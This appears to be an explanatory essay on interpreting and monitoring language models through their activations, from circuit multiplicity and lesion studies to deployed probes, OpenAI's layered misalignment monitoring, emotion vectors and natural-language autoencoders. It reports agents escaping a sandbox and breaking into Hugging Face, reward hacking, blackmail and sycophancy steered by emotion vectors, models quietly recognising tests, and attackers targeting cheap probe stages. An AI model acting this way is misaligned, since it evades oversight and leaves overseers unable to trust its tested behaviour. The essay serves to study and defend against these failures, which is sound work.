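Researchers who name a latent variable or identify a circuit (a part of the network that produces a behaviour) often assume that no other explanation would pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

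They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the function perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. They tested each possible mapping between algorithm and network causally, by changing an intermediate value in both and comparing the outputs. Across the two algorithms, 159 mappings passed every test, so causal tests don't guarantee a unique explanation either.

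The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several functions reduced the number, which gives some hope for language models, since they have to use the same weights for many tasks.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation needs only to predict or control behaviour. This is reasonable for a monitor as long as the competing explanations agree about the cases the monitor will be used on. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found such agreement in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens of varying frequency in the training text. The circuits differed in structure but worked on one another's inputs. In every model but the smallest, connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of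 the performance.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test interchangeability each time by running every explanation on the inputs that produced the others.

### Two networks with the same outputs

A smaller version of the "exclusive or" problem shows how a classifier can fail when networks behave equivalently. Let $x_1$ be 1 when a chatbot copies earlier text and $x_2$ be 1 when the user has asked for repetition. Two networks each raise an alert when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. Both have two hidden units and use $\text{ReLU}$, which sets negative values to zero.

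Network A computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1), \quad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

Network B computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1), \quad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2.$$

A researcher fits a linear classifier to A's hidden units to detect disagreement and gets weights of 1 and −2. The last two columns show the classifier's scores on each network.

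| Case | $x_1, x_2$ | Output of both | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignored request | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Requested chorus | 1, 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier is perfect on A. On B, it still detects the loop but gives the ignored request the lowest score of all, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. No test of the outputs on these four cases would have predicted this. Refitting the classifier on B sets both weights to 1 and solves the problem.

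Refitting the classifier does not always help. Suppose the researcher wants to recognise the requested chorus. In A, the second hidden unit is active only for the chorus. In B, both hidden units are 0 for the chorus and for the ordinary answer, so no classifier can distinguish the two cases at this layer, however many examples it has.

### Damage as subtraction

Researchers use lesion studies to infer what a part does from what goes wrong without it. The inference is simple if damage removes one function and leaves the rest unchanged. Alfonso Caramazza defended a version of this assumption in neuropsychology in the 1980s. He allowed for compensation but assumed that brain damage creates no new mental processes, so a patient's performance reflects the normal system with a local change.

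Martha Farah argued in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994) that the undamaged parts of an interactive system can behave differently because their inputs have changed. In one of her examples, an artificial neural network represented living things mainly by how they look. Damage to its visual features also impaired its knowledge of what living things do, because the remaining features had lost input from the visual ones. A researcher who saw only the symptoms might have inferred that the network had a separate store of knowledge about living things, which it did not.

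A language model with fixed weights shows how the two positions differ. Zeroing one matrix leaves every other weight unchanged, so the damage creates no new mechanisms, whereas no one can guarantee this for a patient. But the compensation experiments show that later layers receive different inputs and produce different outputs, so Farah's objection applies to models too. If the straight-line rule found by Ahmad and colleagues holds, researchers could correct for those changes and still learn something from the lesion.

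Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested lesion reasoning on a system that engineers fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the chip of an early games console and treated three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as its behaviours. They removed transistors one at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. Each of these transistors takes part in simple operations that many programs can use, and only one of the three games happened to depend on it, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading.

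A processor is an imperfect model of a neural network because it has little redundancy and a single fault can stop it completely. Three games are also a very small sample of behaviour. The study still gives a good reason to test a method first on a system where the answer is known. Makou and colleagues did this by training small transformers to follow two different rules and confirming that the rules relied on different components. Their procedure detected the difference, which makes its failure to find one in the Pythia models more informative.

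### Measures calibrated on people

Applying a human diagnostic measure to a neural network assumes that the measure relates to the condition in the same way in both, but this relation is uncertain even in humans. In a review of brain-state research in *Deep Learning Methods in Neuroscience*, Benderskaya, Alifanova and colleagues (2026) describe a study that recorded the brain's electrical activity in 237 patients with disorders of consciousness and 101 healthy people. The study sorted the recordings into five patterns of connectivity and measured how varied each person's patterns were. On average, they were less varied in every patient group than in the healthy group.

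But more varied brain activity does not necessarily mean more experience. In another study from the review, researchers repeatedly woke people from sedation and asked whether they had been dreaming. Two measures of the complexity of brain activity fell under sedation, but were no different when people reported dreams than when they did not. The measures may reflect how aroused the brain is rather than whether the person is having experiences. An equivalent score for a chatbot would also be hard to interpret, because low variety could mean either that the chatbot was stuck in a loop or that the user had asked for a multiplication table.

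Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, separates two problems with such measures. If $C$ means that a system is conscious and $I$ that it shows some indicator, then

$$\frac{P(C\mid I)}{P(\neg C\mid I)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(I\mid C)}{P(I\mid \neg C)}.$$

Suppose 90% of conscious patients and 10% of unconscious ones show the indicator. Finding it in a patient then multiplies the odds of consciousness by nine. If 90% of both conscious and unconscious AI systems had an equivalent property, finding it would not change those odds. The calibration problem is that nobody can measure these shares in AI systems, because nobody has independently established that any of them is conscious. Using the factor of nine from patients instead raises the transfer problem, because it assumes that the indicator relates to consciousness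 in the same way in biological and artificial systems.

One reply is that the right functional organisation is enough for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Koch accepts that this view could justify the transfer, but asks how an indicator would distinguish that organisation in an AI system from a superficial equivalent. Koch proposes comparing biological, hybrid and digital systems to see where the indicators stop agreeing. Disagreement would weaken the case for transfer, while agreement would support it without proving it.

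Impairment is easier to handle than consciousness because researchers can label loops and unanswered questions in the language model's own output. They can then replace the human threshold with a new one. They should be equally ready to discard the human categories, because the classical aphasia syndromes fitted damaged models poorly and there is little evidence that psychiatric symptoms are natural units in a network.

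### What more data can repair

More data helps when the activations contain the information but the classifier weights it badly. Varied examples can break an accidental correlation between the state and another feature, include a second way the same failure arises, or cover more of a curved region. In the two-network example, four labelled cases from B are enough to correct the disagreement detector.

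Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn whether it uses what a probe can read, or to find a backup that stays inactive until something else fails. Recording more normal replies will not show either. They can replace activations with values from other inputs or remove several components together. To choose between explanations that fit equally well, they need an intervention whose result depends on which explanation is correct. Zeroing the second hidden unit distinguishes the two networks in this way, because network A then gives a wrong output only for the requested chorus and network B only for the ignored request.

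If a layer does not contain the information, researchers have to record activations elsewhere in the model. If nobody can establish the correct label, as with consciousness in AI systems, researchers cannot measure how often a classifier is right, even with more recordings or interventions.

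## Using state classifiers on deployed models

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already run activation classifiers on their own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes that now check for misuse in the public versions of Gemini. According to Booth, Anthropic's probes flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. OpenAI uses probes to select which activity by its agents to examine more closely.

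### Reading activations as the model runs

A deployed probe usually takes the residual stream at one layer as its input. The model already computes this vector, so the probe adds only a weighted sum of its entries. For a model with 8 billion parameters and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe adds 4,096 multiplications per token, about half a millionth of the roughly 8 billion the model itself performs. McKenzie and colleagues report that their probes needed about a million times less computation than medium-sized language models used as monitors.

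Only someone who runs the model can record its activations. An outside company can feed the text to a second model, called a sidecar, and attach the probe to that. Goodfire tested this in a project to find personal data for the online retailer Rakuten. It reports that a probe on a sidecar scored 96%, while the same sidecar scored 51% when asked to judge the text itself. Goodfire also says the probe costs 10 to 500 times less than common language-model judges. It found that probes on SAE latents carried over from synthetic to real data better than other methods, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes usually did worse than other methods when the test data differed from the training data.

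A sidecar can detect personal data because the data appears in the text. But its activations come from a different network, so it can't detect an unusual state in the monitored model unless the text already shows signs of it.

The probe's token scores then have to become one score for the episode. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared several ways of doing this at Anthropic. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about bioweapons. Averaging over a long prompt worked badly because a short dangerous passage gets lost in it. A better method updates a moving average $m_t$ with each new token score $s_t$ and keeps the highest value it reaches:

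$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}, \qquad \text{episode score} = \max_t m_t.$$

If ten neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the plain average is only 0.06, but the moving average reaches 0.90. A single token scoring 0.9 would raise the moving average to only 0.48, so one odd word is less likely to set off an alarm.

Scoring an episode by its highest token score makes false alarms more likely in longer episodes. Suppose each token of normal text has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold. If tokens were independent, 0.5% of 500-token replies and 63% of 100,000-token agent runs would raise a false alarm. Neighbouring tokens have related scores, so the real rate rises more slowly with length. Developers should still set the threshold using whole episodes of the same length as those they will monitor.

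### Probes compared with separate classifiers

Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues studied how much of this added cost they could save by reusing the main model's own computation. They compared several methods of doing this against separate classifiers of different sizes, measuring detection at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. An asterisk in the table marks costs they call illustrative because the true values depend on confidential details of the model.

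| Method | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on averaged activations | 0.1%* | Worse than the smallest, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1%* | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Retrained copy of the last layer | 4.25%* | About equal to the one costing 25% |

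The added question is whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, and the probe uses the activations at the question's last token. Processing the question takes extra computation and can delay the answer. A probe that monitors the model's output causes almost no delay, because it can score each token while the model writes the next.

Using two stages improved the trade-off between cost and detection. A probe screens every prompt and passes only the suspicious ones to a large classifier. If the probe costs $c_1$, the classifier costs $c_2$ and the probe passes on a share $f$ of harmless prompts, the average cost is

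$$c = c_1 + f c_2.$$

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, the second stage uses as much as the main model, and 5% of harmless prompts are passed on, the total is 5.1%, about a twentieth of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. Cunningham and colleagues found that a good first stage could cut compute more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Some combinations did slightly better than the large classifier alone. They think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so the first removes some cases that the second would have wrongly flagged. Google also found that pairing probes with prompted language models gave the best accuracy for little compute, and *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research review, draws the same conclusion from a later Anthropic system.

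These results come from attacks that people wrote against other models, without access to the probes. An attacker who knows about the first stage has a strong reason to target the probe, because a prompt that gets past it never reaches the stronger classifier. Google has begun to automate the search for such attacks with AlphaEvolve, its system for improving programs, and reports early positive results.

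### What happens after an alarm

A company can block a flagged answer, pass the case to a slower check or call in a person. Each later check receives the false alarms of the one before it, and these will greatly outnumber real cases when the state is rare. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a system with four layers and a human response at the end.

| Layer | Method | What it examines |
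|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing language model | Recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An investigating AI agent | The full history of the case, with the option of running code in isolation |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other records |

The reviewer looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for events that may need immediate intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even if nobody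 has to stop it, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the extra false alarms. It is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic they did not flag.

This sample gives an estimate of how many cases the probes miss. If the reviewer finds two real cases in it, the unflagged traffic probably contains about 40. But the estimate is rough, and it assumes that the reviewer recognises every case. If the probes miss 40 cases, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains none of them, and if they miss ten, the chance is 60%. Sampling can therefore reveal common failures of the probes but will often miss rare ones. It also requires the reviewer to examine at least 5% of this traffic, even if the probes flag nothing.

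OpenAI tested the system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also reports a live detection in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured address-lookup service and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment.

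These times are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. The times also provide little evidence about activation probes. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. If that was already the rule in September, the first alarm came from a language model examining the agent's reasoning and actions. The replay tested the whole system rather than the probes alone.

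*Rogue AI agents*, an essay on monitoring, argues that reading internal signals must offer a safety benefit over simpler behavioural checks. OpenAI's random sample can be used to test part of this. If the reviewer confirms many more real cases per thousand flagged episodes than per thousand sampled ones, the probes are good at selecting episodes for review. Showing that activations were necessary would still require a comparison with a text-only filter that uses similar compute.

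OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the July incident began, so no threshold could have helped. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tool access for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

Alarms can also influence training decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that researchers track flags for misaligned behaviour during training and consider them when deciding whether to continue or change a run. This is less risky than rewarding the model for producing fewer flags, which can leave only the failures the monitor misses.

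Goodfire has built probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the behaviour and that probes can detect it in real time. These are again the company's own claims. The title also goes beyond what a probe can show, since a signal can accompany cheating without the model representing its own conduct as cheating.

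### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers may also want to monitor conditions that make misbehaviour more likely. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) studies one possible group of such conditions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then took the average $\mu_e$ over the stories for emotion $e$ and subtracted the average $\bar\mu$ over all emotions:

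$$u_e = \mu_e - \bar\mu.$$

These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral texts and found the principal components $p_k$ that covered half the variance. They removed these from each vector:

$$v_e = u_e - \sum_k (p_k^\top u_e)\,p_k.$$

Most of the results use a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The method is similar to the one for persona vectors, but the stories are about fictional characters, so the vectors represent emotions as concepts. Further tests are needed to show that these vectors are related to the chatbot's own behavior.

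The researchers tested whether the vectors respond to more than emotional words. In the test message, a user cheerfully reports taking Tylenol, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. The activity therefore followed the danger of the situation rather than the user's stated mood.

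The vectors also predicted the tone of the next reply. Their activity at the last token before the reply correlated at 0.87 with their average activity over the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for their activity at the end of the user's message. This suggests that the model had begun to prepare a reply with a tone separate from the user's, but the test used only eight prompts.

The most detailed behavioural test concerned preferences. The model chose between the two activities in every ordered pair from a list of 64, making 4,032 choices. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Across the 64 activities, Elo scores correlated at 0.71 with activity on the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with activity on the "hostile" vector.

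If the 64 activities were independent, the largest chance correlation among 171 vectors would typically be about 0.35, so picking the strongest results wouldn't explain correlations this large. But the activities came from eight categories, such as helpful, neutral and unsafe. Much of the correlation may come from differences between categories, which leaves far fewer independent cases.

Steering gives better evidence. The researchers added a vector to the model's activations while it processed the descriptions of half the activities, and added nothing for the other half. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model were equally likely to pick either of two activities, steering one of them would change its chance of being picked to 77% with "blissful" or 15% with "hostile".

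The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors and compared each one's steering effect with its original correlation. The two agreed closely ($r = 0.85$). Since all 35 vectors were built the same way and added at the same strength, this is a much stricter control than random directions. However, that strength was half the typical length of the residual stream vector, which is a large change. Adding "hostile" to the description of an activity may also change what the activity appears to be, rather than how the model ranks it. Choosing between two descriptions is also a self-report, which may not match what the model does on an actual task.

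Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors causally influence how often the model engages in reward hacking, blackmail and sycophancy. The vectors are therefore candidates for an early warning of these behaviors, but a causal effect under steering does not show how many naturally occurring failures a monitor would catch, or how often it would raise a false alarm.

### A local signal, a lasting state and a feeling

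An emotion vector's activity follows the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words and can change from one phrase to the next, so it does not measure a state in the sense used for the looping chatbot. When a text mentions a calm friend and later refers back to "her", the vector for calm becomes active again at that word, whatever the speaker's emotion.

The researchers looked for a more lasting signal. They created dialogues in which a character's emotion was openly expressed, hidden or irrelevant to the topic, and trained a logistic regression to recognise 15 emotions across all of them. Accuracy on held-out dialogues was 71% to 83% in four of the five conditions and 39% in the fifth, where the character was discussing a neutral topic. Guessing would give about 7%, so the classifier worked by ordinary standards.

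The researchers then applied the classifier to a large collection of natural documents. It barely responded to any of them, and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. They conclude that if a lasting emotional state exists, the model may represent it nonlinearly or leave the information at earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it.

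A high "desperate" reading in one sentence might only mean that the user has described a desperate person. Position on the Assistant Axis had the same problem, because the latest user message predicted much of it. Someone monitoring a long conversation would therefore have to combine readings over many tokens and check that the result persists when the subject changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term *functional emotions* for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person under the influence of an emotion, and that depend on the model's internal representations of emotion. The researchers state that the term does not imply subjective experience, and none of their experiments tests for it. A novelist's detailed notes on grief can influence every later chapter without the notebook feeling anything. But showing that a representation has a function is not evidence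 that experience is absent either. The measurements are useful for predicting behaviour whether or not the model has experiences.

### Describing activations in ordinary language

Probes for misuse, cheating or emotions require someone to choose the labels first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an unsupervised method that describes activations in text. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* turns an activation vector $h$ into text, and the *reconstructor* uses only that text to produce an estimate $\hat h$ of the vector. Reinforcement learning trains them together to minimize the error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$.

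The text has to carry information about the activations for the reconstructor to recover them, but training does not directly reward the text for being true or easy to understand. Suppose the text describes the user as a nurse who is in a hurry. If the reconstructor uses only the user's occupation, the claim about being in a hurry can be false without increasing the error. The two models could also come to use an ordinary phrase with a meaning that only they share. The researchers acknowledge that training does not explicitly encourage faithful explanations, but they report that the explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models. They also checked their case studies with independent methods.

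The method also takes a lot of computation. If each description is 100 tokens long, describing the activations at every token of a reply would mean generating roughly 100 times as much text as the reply itself. The method is therefore better suited to investigating selected cases than to constant monitoring. In a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to these descriptions did better than the alternatives, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Once researchers have identified a possible state from a description, they can collect labelled examples and fit an ordinary probe for it.

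Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The measured rate of such recognition exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model almost never mentioned a test. Interpreting these figures, which are Anthropic's own, requires knowing how often the descriptions mention tests during ordinary conversations, since the verbalizer may sometimes introduce the idea when it isn't in the activations.

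A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so, and this matters because the recognition may change its behaviour. The Decoder describes an earlier study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, edited models' written reasoning. Removing remarks about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding them made it less common. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises could therefore be misleading about how it behaves elsewhere.

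Tests can also overstate how often a model fails. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what an evaluation is testing for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. When a model often recognizes tests, there is therefore reason to doubt its exact measured failure rate, but the recognition does not show whether the true rate is higher or lower.
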